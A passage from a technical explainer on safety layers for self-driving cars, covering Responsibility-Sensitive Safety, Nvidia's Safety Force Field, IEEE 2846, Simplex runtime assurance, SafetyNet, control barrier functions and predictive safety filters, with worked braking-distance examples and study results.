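The last rule can justify breaking a traffic rule. In an example from Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an object suddenly appears in the car's path and the car swerves into the next lane despite the lane markings.

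RSS is designed to allow the kind of driving that Waymo calls "confidently assertive". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to slow down, because a car following it would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in a logic of duties and permissions, with a duty to avoid aggressive driving and permission to drive assertively. It treats the line between aggressive and assertive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

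### Reachable sets and the Safety Force Field

Another approach is to calculate a reachable set for each road user, meaning every position it could occupy at each future moment. The planner avoids trajectories that would put the autonomous vehicle in one of those positions at the same time. Suppose another car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere between 16 and 21.5 metres further along the road. After two seconds, it could be between 24 and 46 metres along, so the uncertainty has quadrupled from 5.5 metres to 22.

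If these sets included everything physically possible, they would soon fill the road, as in the earlier example of the two pedestrians. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a version by Matthias Althoff's group that leaves out any behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. For example, an oncoming car might be physically able to swerve across the centre line, but the planner does not have to keep that space free. Like RSS, this method can guarantee that the car won't cause a collision in the next second or two, but another road user could still hit it.

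Nvidia's version is the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a layer that can sit on top of any driving software. Each road user has a safety procedure, which for a car is to brake firmly to a stop while holding a steady course. The car's "claimed set" is every point in space and time it could occupy during this procedure if it braked at any rate between the required minimum and the physical maximum.

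As long as two cars' claimed sets don't overlap, both cars can still stop safely and can drive as they like. When the sets are about to overlap, each car must act at least as safely as its safety procedure would. Two cars approaching head-on reach this point when the distance between them equals the sum of their stopping distances. If each car can stop in 40 metres, neither has to brake when they are 100 metres apart, but both must brake when they are 80 metres apart.

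Braking isn't always the best option, so the software tests different combinations of steering and braking and permits those that reduce the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure would. If another car cuts in from the right, for example, the vehicle may swerve left instead of only braking. If there is also a car on its left, it may have to brake hard and follow the road.

Nistér and colleagues think the Safety Force Field has an advantage when cars merge in heavy traffic. A car edging diagonally into a slow queue is not clear of the car behind it either lengthwise or sideways, so a model that checks the two distances separately would forbid the manoeuvre. The Safety Force Field considers the cars' actual shapes and allows it. RSS has separate definitions for merging routes and for places without lanes, so this criticism applies mainly to its simpler formulas. Mobileye considered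 the two models very similar and accused Nvidia of imitation in *Innovation Requires Originality*.

### What a car may assume about others

All these methods depend on assumptions about what other people will do. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview by IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and happening at a "credible or measurable" rate. The overview gives the example of a pedestrian suddenly leaping sideways into the road, which is physically possible but not something drivers normally plan for.

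The standard lists the quantities that a safety model must assume limits for in a set of common situations. When one car follows another, the quantity is how hard the car in front might brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the quantities include speed, direction and reaction time. The standard writes the limits as symbols, and developers have to justify the numbers they use.

The pedestrian speed that a planner assumes can matter a great deal. Studies that IEEE reviewed found average walking speeds of between 1.5 and about 1.9 m/s at intersections, but one study recorded a jaywalker moving at 4.6 m/s. In two seconds, a pedestrian covers 3 metres at the lowest of these speeds and over 9 metres at the highest. A planner that assumes the average speed would drive past someone for whom a more cautious planner would slow down.

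Regulations set only a few such numbers when IEEE prepared the overview. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that value instead of 8 in the earlier example raises the shorter distance from 19 to 30.3 metres, so the 30-metre gap is again a breach.

IEEE's working group has since published guidance on choosing and validating the values, and prepared an amendment to the standard. IEEE 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that it does not guarantee a system's overall safety. A company could therefore follow the standard even if its car fails to detect a pedestrian.

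### How the envelopes perform on recorded traffic

Mattas and colleagues tested RSS on drone recordings of German motorways. They compared it with two models from UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and at the time applied only up to 60 km/h. One of these models is a formula for cut-ins, and the other simulates a competent and careful human driver. The researchers also compared RSS with their own "fuzzy" model, which brakes harder as the danger grows.

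Under the UN formula, an automated car is expected to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed between the two cars in m/s. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the system's delay. If a car at 10 km/h moves in front of an automated car at 60 km/h, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres. If the slower car moves in closer than that, the crash counts as unpreventable under the regulation.

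The researchers replayed the 99 most severe cut-ins with each of the models in place of the driver who had to react. Human drivers had avoided a crash every time, so a model that crashed would set too low a standard. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided all 99 crashes, while the careful-driver model crashed 9 times and the UN formula 14 times. The two UN models react only once there is an emergency. Where they crashed, the human drivers had seen the cut-in coming and slowed early, so they never braked harder than 3 m/s².

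The study also looked for unnecessary braking, using 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes. RSS triggered braking in 786 of them, or about one in 310. The fuzzy model triggered it in 15,782, but usually braked gently. RSS braked hard almost every time, and in one case reduced the car's speed by 25 m/s. It brakes this hard because its definition classes every distance as either safe or dangerous, and such braking would surprise the drivers behind.

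In some simulated cut-ins, RSS braking caused the collision. A car was travelling much faster than a neighbour that was slowly drifting into its lane a short distance ahead. If the faster car had kept its speed, it would have passed before the neighbour entered its lane. RSS made it brake, and the two collided. The researchers were comparing RSS with their own model and did not calibrate the parameters, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But the hard braking comes from the structure of the rule, and different parameters would not remove it.

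In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated 5,923 normal car-following episodes and 223 near crashes, all from recordings of drivers in Shanghai, with RSS built into two automated speed controllers. RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe. With one controller and a modified version of RSS, the average minimum time to collision in most of the near crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

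The modification addressed the complaint that RSS keeps cars too far apart. It replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a fixed gap for standing traffic. For a car at a steady 30 m/s in the first example above, the change in acceleration would shorten the 79-metre distance by about 8 metres, before adding the fixed gap. In simulations, the modified version allowed higher speeds and shorter gaps than the original. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) had also reported that the long distances reduce traffic efficiency, and proposed changes for adaptive cruise control.

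*Vision Zero*, also from Mobileye, claims that RSS need not reduce traffic flow. Much of this disagreement may be due to the choice of parameters. If cars 5 metres long all travel at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour with 79-metre gaps, 3,090 with the human-like 30 metres and 4,490 with 19 metres. Compared with human-like gaps, RSS can therefore reduce a road's capacity by more than half or increase it by almost half, depending on how hard the designers assume the cars will brake.

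Calibration can also improve safety. According to *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model*, Xu and colleagues tuned RSS on near-crashes from the Shanghai recordings and found it safer than both the untuned version and the human drivers. In *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) calibrated RSS for pedestrians and found it safer than AEB or human drivers in conflicts between cars and pedestrians.

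But calibrating an envelope on ordinary driving could make the policy breach it less often without making the policy drive any more safely. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts how road users will move, estimates RSS limits such as maximum braking from recorded traffic, partly to make the model less conservative. If developers set a safety layer's limits this way, using the same kind of recordings that trained the policy, the envelope could move towards the margins that people already keep.

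### Objections to the guarantee

The most obvious weakness is that other people may not behave as assumed. If the car ahead brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds. In simulations by Mattas and colleagues, RSS cars sometimes crashed at very high speed when the car ahead braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this but reply that some limit is unavoidable, because a car prepared for infinitely hard braking would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still. In the 19-metre example, the gap would grow to 75 metres.

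A hidden obstacle can cause a crash even if the car ahead never brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, the permitted 19 metres behind another, when the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car 40 metres away. With no room to swerve and the same half-second response, the following car hits the stationary one at about 24 m/s, or 53 mph. RSS lets the following car assume that the one in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party, because the driver who swerved wasn't involved in it. They argue that motorway traffic would be impossible if everyone planned for this.

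They similarly assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly step out. How safe this is depends on the speed and behaviour that designers consider reasonable on a particular street. The Safety Force Field instead places imaginary road users at blind corners and behind parked vehicles, wherever someone could reasonably be. Designers still have to decide how fast those imaginary people can move, so either model fails if a child runs faster than expected.

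Friction is a harder problem because it can change while a car is driving correctly. With the 19-metre parameters, two cars at 15 m/s need a gap of about 10 metres. If the rear car reaches ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is still on dry road, the safe distance rises to 58 metres. The rear car cannot widen the gap by 48 metres in time. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that environmental conditions can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules. Designers can use different parameters for wet or icy roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, but the car needs information about the ice before reaching it.

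Another objection is that RSS defines safety in terms of blame, though a crash causes the same injuries whoever is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible for hitting them. A company could therefore report that its cars had never caused a crash under RSS, even if they had been in many that a more cautious driver would have avoided.

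Part of the reply is that no driver can rule out every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another, which answers the charge that RSS cars may ignore other people's mistakes. Crash data would be needed to show whether this duty prevents as many injuries as slowing down earlier would.

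Blame can also depend on the model used to assign it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous situations and tests whether a reference driver could have avoided the crash. It uses the fuzzy model as its main reference and compares the results with those from RSS and the UN's careful driver model, to see whether the results depend on the choice of model.

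### Why red lights and school buses need separate rules

A collision envelope mostly restricts a car's movement relative to other road users. When none are nearby, a car can drive at twice the speed limit or run a red light without breaching the RSS safe distances. RSS uses traffic lights only to decide which of two conflicting routes has priority. A car passing a stopped school bus may also keep a safe distance from everything it can see, and RSS may let it assume that no child will run out from behind the bus.

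Nistér and colleagues say that a car can obey the Safety Force Field and still break the rules of the road. It could drive into a junction, stop there and block the crossing traffic, because the Safety Force Field always allows a car to stand still. They deliberately kept traffic rules out of this layer so that emergency braking wouldn't depend on whether the software had correctly read a sign, such as one banning U-turns on Thursday afternoons. Their design handles right of way in another layer, which has to recognise lights and signs and know the local rules.

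Keeping the layers separate makes the collision check simpler and more dependable, but when a company advertises a formally proven safety layer, the proof may not cover red lights. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* points out that following the letter of the law doesn't ensure low risk either. For example, a car can drive at the speed limit past a row of parked cars with children playing between them.

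Engineers translate traffic rules into statements that software can test at every moment of a drive. They often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A speed limit needs only "always", because the car's speed must always stay at or below a maximum. A red-light rule also needs "until", and might read: always, if the light is red and the car is before the stop line, the car stays before the line until the light turns green. Similarly, a school-bus rule requires the car to stay back until the bus stops flashing its red lights.

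*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues) uses signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. This logic can measure the margin by which a drive kept or broke a rule. With a limit of 30 mph, a drive that peaks at 28 scores +2 and one that peaks at 33 scores −3. Developers can then enforce the rule as either a hard or a soft constraint.

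Translating a traffic rule into formal terms is often easier than establishing the facts it refers to. The school-bus rule works only if the software recognises the vehicle as a school bus, detects the flashing lights and correctly identifies whether the road's layout exempts oncoming traffic. Rules also have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. If the formal rule omits this exception, the car will stay stopped despite the officer's signal. Including it allows the car to cross the limit whenever its software classifies a gesture as an officer's signal, so mistaking a pedestrian's wave for one could send the car through a red light without breaching any rule as written.

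## How does a safety layer overrule a learned policy?

A safety envelope protects people only if some component keeps the car inside it when the learned policy's commands would take the car outside. A safety layer can do this by handing control to a simpler controller, replacing an unsafe trajectory with a safer one, changing a command just enough to keep the car within the envelope, or blocking any command that would leave the car without a safe way out. All these methods treat the policy as untrusted, so they don't depend on whether it has learned the limits.

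### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test complicated new controllers on machines where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A simple backup controller, which engineers understand much better, may only stop the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and gives control to the backup when the situation becomes dangerous.

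The switch from the learned policy to the backup is difficult to time. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry and the backup can brake at 8 m/s², so the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may travel another 6 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor therefore has to switch when the lorry is at least 31 metres away. Switching at 60 metres would also be safe, but it would take control from the policy in many situations it could have handled.

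Designers have chosen the switching point in several ways. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates the car's reachable set during the drive and switches to the backup controller if this set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a rotating inverted pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the backup could still rebalance it. The rover's surroundings were too varied for this, so they used a safety envelope instead.

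*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. On a car, a single false alarm would leave the backup driving for the rest of the trip. The paper's design returns control to the learned policy once switching back is safe, and retrains the policy after its mistakes. But if the monitor switches back too readily, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and make the car unstable. One remedy is to use two distance thresholds, for example switching to the backup at 31 metres and back to the policy only beyond 40.

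Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the burden of proof on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. The backup can be very simple. One aviation system prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over with a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, and the untrusted controller it overrides can be a human pilot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof about the backup with checks during operation. It proves that this keeps the system safe even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands, and demonstrates the approach with neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft.

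### SafetyNet and trajectory checking

A safety layer can overrule a learned policy without taking over the whole task. It can reject one trajectory, substitute another, and check the policy's next proposal a fraction of a second later. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested such a system at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and reported unusually full results.

Their learned policy imitated 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer put each trajectory through three groups of checks:

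- **Physical limits:** acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and steering had to stay within bounds that the team had established in vehicle tests.
- **Traffic rules:** the trajectory could not run a stop sign or red light, violate another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk:** the car could not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, or come too close to them in distance or time.

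If the policy's trajectory passed every check, the car followed it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applied the same checks to these and chose the passing trajectory closest to the policy's. A design like this needs a fallback for when no alternative passes.

To measure the effect, the researchers had their software drive the car in simulations based on another 80 hours of recordings, cut into 25-second scenes. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid hitting the car. The researchers counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road.

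| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned policy alone | With the rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness (falling behind the human driver) | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer caught most of the policy's bad proposals, some of which came from cutting corners and others from treating a bus as if it were the size of a car. But there were still 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles. Many may have been brushes with the edge of the road, but a real car that did this would still be unfit to drive alone. Vitelli and colleagues regard the extra passiveness as a necessary trade-off.

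The team also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers supervising. The layer routinely overruled the policy, and its own trajectories controlled the car about 7.9% of the time. The distance was too short to confirm the simulated collision rate, which works out to only 0.7 collisions per 150 miles.

In simulation, even policies trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions once the safety layer was active. Vitelli and colleagues concluded that developers could safely deploy immature policies with such a layer. That seems too optimistic, because a worse policy relies more on the layer and will encounter more situations that its rules don't cover. In one simulated failure, the layer approved a trajectory close to the line separating the car from oncoming traffic because it had no rule about distance from lane boundaries. An oncoming vehicle then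 suddenly changed speed, and the layer could no longer find a trajectory that kept a comfortable distance from it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula for the car's remaining safety margin, written *h*. It is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. The safety layer limits how quickly the margin may shrink, and tightens that limit as the edge gets closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the standard version, in which the rate of change *h′* must satisfy:

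h′ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designers choose. If α is 0.5 per second and the margin is 5 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 2.5 metres per second at that moment. A car that always used the full allowance would have about 3 metres left after one second and 1.8 after two, and the margin would never reach zero. Some earlier methods didn't let the margin shrink at all, so a car couldn't close a gap even when it was large.

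Suppose a car must keep a gap *d* of at least 1.4 seconds times its speed *v*, so h = d − 1.4v. The gap changes at the lead car's speed minus the following car's speed, and *v* changes at the following car's acceleration *a*. This gives:

h′ = v_lead − v − 1.4a

Suppose the car is driving at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead car travelling at 20 m/s. The margin is 40 − 35 = 5 metres. If α is 0.5, the condition becomes −5 − 1.4a ≥ −2.5, so *a* can be at most about −1.8 m/s², which means the car must brake at least that hard. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the layer replaces it with −1.8 m/s², the closest permitted value. If the policy already brakes at 3 m/s², the layer changes nothing.

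The choice of α affects how early the layer intervenes, even when the minimum gap is the same. With α at 2, the same car could accelerate at up to 3.6 m/s², because the layer would brake later. With α at 0.1, it would already have to brake at 3.2 m/s².

The safety layer finds the closest permitted command by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and scale-model cars. In their own cruise-control design, the minimum gap is a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed is a soft one, so the car gives up the chosen speed if the two conflict.

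### When the brakes cannot do what the filter requires

The formula can also require harder braking than the tyres can provide. Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s, 43 metres behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. The required gap is 42 metres, so the car is inside its envelope by 1 metre. But the condition is now −20 − 1.4a ≥ −0.5, which requires braking at about 13.9 m/s², while ordinary tyres on a dry road can manage perhaps 8 to 10 m/s².

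If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car keeps driving at 10 m/s, they won't collide, but the gap will fall as much as 3.8 metres short of the required distance. If the lead car also brakes at 8 m/s², the following car will hit it at about 10.6 m/s (24 mph), even if both start braking at the same instant. The envelope let the car reach a state where braking can't guarantee that it avoids a collision, because the envelope's limit ignores braking capacity.

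Designers can correct the envelope by working backwards from the brakes. While the car brakes at a rate *b*, its falling speed reduces the required gap by 1.4*b* metres every second. The actual gap shrinks faster than this until the difference in speed has fallen to 1.4*b*. If that difference is Δ at the start, the margin shrinks in the meantime by:

(Δ − 1.4b)²/(2b)

With Δ at 20 m/s and *b* at 8 m/s², this is about 4.8 metres, so the car needs a gap of 46.8 metres before it starts braking, rather than the original formula's 42. On a wet road, with braking limited to 4 m/s², it needs about 68 metres. These figures assume that the lead car keeps its speed. If the lead car might brake at 8 m/s², the following car needs at least 50 metres on the dry road, even with an instant response. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore includes the front car's braking in its formula.

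Ames and colleagues found the same problem in their cruise-control simulation. The first version kept the required gap but exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration, because it set no limit on the force at the wheels. They then derived barrier functions that respect a maximum braking force. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) likewise found that when the available force is limited, parameters such as α strongly affect whether any permitted command exists. Adjusting them during the drive can help.

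### Predictive safety filters

A suitable barrier function is hard to find for anything as complicated as a car in traffic. Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, can closely approximate the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the states that break a limit. But *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing the system. With a grid of 100 values for each quantity, four quantities require 100 million points and eight require 10 quadrillion.

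In each cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's command, stays within every limit and ends somewhere the car can remain safe indefinitely. That might mean standing still, but not somewhere dangerous such as a railway crossing. The car carries out only the first step before the filter plans again. This method avoids having to calculate the whole safe set in advance. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) set out an early version, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) developed it for more complicated motion.

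Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², and the filter plans every half-second. The policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². After half a second, the car would have travelled 10.25 metres and reached 21 m/s. It would then need another 27.6 metres to stop. The total is 37.8 metres, so a safe backup plan still exists and the filter accepts the command.

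Half a second later, the lorry is 29.75 metres away and the policy again commands 2 m/s². This time the car would need 41 metres in total to stop, so the filter rejects the command and searches for the closest safe alternative. Braking at about 6.2 m/s² for the next half-second, then at the full 8, would just stop the car in time. A real filter would keep some distance in reserve. If the search fails, the car can continue with the previous plan, which leads to a safe stop.

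Model predictive shielding, a simpler related method, simulates one step of the policy followed by a fixed backup, such as full braking. If that isn't safe, it starts the backup immediately instead of searching for the closest safe command. In the same example, it would brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6.2. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more serious source of unnecessary caution. Such designs can be too cautious because they judge whether the backup would be safe, even if the policy's own manoeuvre is safer.

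For example, the policy may be steering round the lorry into an empty lane. Halfway through, the car is too close to the lorry to brake in time, so shielding would forbid the manoeuvre. A method called gatekeeper also tests what would happen if the backup started later. If following the policy for two seconds would put the car in the empty lane, where it can brake safely, gatekeeper lets the policy continue. Kim, Menon and colleagues proved that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where shielding does, and it can do so in others too. But gatekeeper has to predict the policy's behaviour for longer.

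Predictive filters can also run out of permitted plans and fail if the car deviates even slightly from the model's predictions, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They propose a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows the car to exceed its limits, with a penalty for doing so. Solving it also guides the car back to where the original filter works.

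This makes the limit soft, but a soft limit can be stronger than the fixed crash penalties described earlier. Suppose a car gains 3 points for each metre it intrudes on the required gap. If the penalty is 5 points per metre, any intrusion loses points, so the car will intrude only when it has no alternative. A penalty of 5x² for an intrusion of *x* metres would be too weak near zero, and the car would score best by intruding 0.3 metres. Schoellig and colleagues note that a sufficiently steep linear penalty has the same effect as the hard limit whenever the car can satisfy that limit. This holds for convex problems, which have no separate local solutions, but choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right is not a convex problem.

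### What makes an envelope inviolable

The same argument explains why the policy cannot override any of these designs. Suppose every state in a set *S* is within the limits, and from each one at least one available command keeps the car in *S* until the next check, whatever other road users do within the designers' assumptions. Mathematicians call such a set control invariant. If the car starts in *S* and only commands that keep it there reach the brakes and steering, it will still be in *S* at the next check. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the car stays within the limits for the whole drive.

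This proof doesn't depend on the policy's goals or training. Even if the policy commanded full acceleration at every step, the car would stay inside *S*, provided that four assumptions about the car hold.

The learned policy must have no path to the actuators that bypasses the safety layer. Nesti and colleagues achieve this with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, while a second handles sensing, the safety monitor, the backup controller and the actuators. The network's commands can reach the motors only through the second machine. The isolation also prevents a fault or cyberattack in the network's machine from altering the monitor's code or settings.

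A safety layer must permit only states from which the car has a fallback. The car with a 43-metre gap did not meet this requirement. A car whose layer checks trajectories one at a time can also fail to meet it, as SafetyNet's failure near the dividing line showed. Designers therefore have to account for the car's actual abilities, which change as its tyres wear.

The computation must finish in time. In the 43-metre example, the gap closes by 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, twice the remaining margin. A fast average isn't enough, because one slow calculation could come at the worst moment. Nesti and colleagues point out that the graphics processors that run neural networks shorten the average response but make delays highly variable. Their system can switch to the backup if the network misses a deadline. The monitor and backup must also meet deadlines, so they run on the protected side, under an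 operating system built for predictable timing. Even when every calculation finishes on time, the computer holds each command until the next update. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) examines how the update frequency affects whether a car using cruise control stays safe between updates.

The assumptions about the car and its surroundings must also hold. The cruise-control guarantee in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lapses if the front vehicle slows down contrary to the model's assumptions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) treats unexpected slopes and air resistance as disturbances. On a 5% downhill gradient, a car whose controller is designed for flat roads brakes about 0.5 m/s² less than calculated. With the 1.4-second rule and α at 0.5, its gap could settle about 1.4 metres below the minimum. Designers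 can add a margin for such errors if they know how large the errors can get, but a margin helps little if the layer, like the policy, fails to detect a pedestrian.

Even if the learned policy cannot take the car outside the safety envelope, it can affect how often the car's safety depends on the conditions the envelope assumes. A policy that follows the car ahead at the minimum distance the envelope allows relies on the brakes delivering 8 m/s² every time that car slows sharply.

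### Recent filters with more than one way out

Older safety filters rely on a single intended manoeuvre or a single fallback, which may turn out to be unusable. Two filters published in 2026 address this weakness. Both experiments with cars were run in simulation, so they did not test supervised driver assistance or driverless cars in service.

Many learned policies produce several manoeuvres with different probabilities. A conventional filter takes the most likely one and looks for a safe trajectory near it. If a wall blocks that route, the filter may stop the car safely and leave it there. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes a filter that searches for a safe trajectory that is likely under the policy's whole set of manoeuvres. The filter can move from a blocked option to an open one without a special rule for switching.

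The new filter was tested in a simulated car park with four possible goals, using policies trained by reinforcement learning for each goal. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the initially favoured side. The filter reached a goal in 98 scenarios when it planned 1 second ahead and 99 when it planned 2 seconds ahead, with no collisions. A filter that followed only the most likely proposal never reached a goal when the wall was there. In the 50 scenarios without a wall, it reached a goal every time when it planned 2 seconds ahead, but not when it planned 1 second ahead.

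However, that filter and one that processed every proposal separately also had no collisions. The new filter's improvement was in the car's progress, which matters because a filter that strands cars gives developers a reason to weaken it. It took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, which left little room for a slow calculation within the simulation's 100-millisecond step. The obstacles never moved, and the car's top speed was 3 m/s. Jun and Joa say their method does not guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step. It therefore doesn't meet the second condition for an inviolable envelope.

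*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety filter several fallbacks. The filter simulates each of them for a few seconds, discards those that break a limit, and chooses the one that leaves the widest range of permitted commands. It then changes the original command only as much as needed to bring it within that range. In the driving experiment, a car travelling at about 10 m/s on a three-lane road met a patch of black ice with obstacles in one or two lanes. The filter had no information about the ice until the car reached it. Its fallbacks were braking, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, and continuing with the original plan.

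| Fallbacks available | Filter | Failures in 100 trials | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking only | four earlier designs | 62 to 78 | 0.2 to 23 ms |
| Left lane change only | four earlier designs | 30 to 76 | 0.2 to 23 ms |
| Right lane change only | four earlier designs | 14 to 82 | 0.2 to 23 ms |
| All four options | new filter, but choosing the smallest correction | 34 | 19 ms |
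| All four options | earlier multiple-backup design | 0 | 494 ms |
| All four options | new filter | 0 | 5.9 ms |

The fourth row shows a risk in the common principle that a safety layer should change the policy's command as little as possible. A small correction now can use up the space the car needs for a larger one later. With the same options, the rule that kept more choices open eliminated the failures. The slower design in the fifth row also uses the smallest correction and had no failures, so the smallest correction isn't always a bad choice.

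The experiment probably makes braking look like a worse fallback than it is. The simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels, which roughly doubles its stopping distance if its weight is evenly spread. The driver was a conventional planning program, not a learned policy, and the researchers had removed its obstacle avoidance so that the filter would have something to correct. Zero failures in 100 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Most importantly, the filter checked only the next 3 seconds. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues can guarantee continued safety only under stricter conditions, where fallbacks lead to a permanently safe state and roads and obstacles don't change unexpectedly, which rules out sudden ice.

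A correction can also make the policy's next proposal worse. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), using robot arms that had learned tasks from human demonstrations. When a barrier function pushed an arm away from a moving object, the arm often ended up in positions missing from the policy's training data. In simulation, the policy completed 91% of its tasks without a safety filter and only 4% with the barrier function. Slowing or stopping the arm along its intended path kept it safe, and the policy still completed 69% to 72% of its tasks, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact.

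A self-driving car's policy could have the same difficulty after a sideways correction leaves the car at an odd angle between lanes. Braking along the intended path would avoid this, but it is also the first manoeuvre to fail on ice.

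## What does a policy learn when it is trained with safety limits?

A safety layer can override a policy that has learned nothing about safety, but it will have to do so constantly. Developers therefore also build limits into training so that the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions. They can penalise breaches, cap the expected number of breaches, train the policy to predict a rule-based scorer's outputs, or keep the safety layer running during training.

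### Penalties in the reward

The simplest way to train a policy with safety limits is to subtract points for unsafe behaviour, but a policy trained only on these penalties can learn to drive too slowly or barely move. In simulations in *DriveMind* (2025), policies trained only with a collision penalty ended up barely moving. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a policy on only the safety terms of a standard driving score. The policy avoided collisions well but made slow progress, and its overall score was 72.0. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4.

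A reward for progress can outweigh a penalty subtracted for unsafe driving, so some developers multiply the reward by safety scores instead. In the second training stage of *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), a trajectory gets no reward if its score for avoiding collisions or for staying on the road is zero, however much progress it makes. But training still maximises the average reward. If a cautious manoeuvre always gets 0.8, and a bold one gets 0.9 but crashes 5% of the time, the bold one averages 0.855 and the policy learns to prefer it.

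### A budget for breaches

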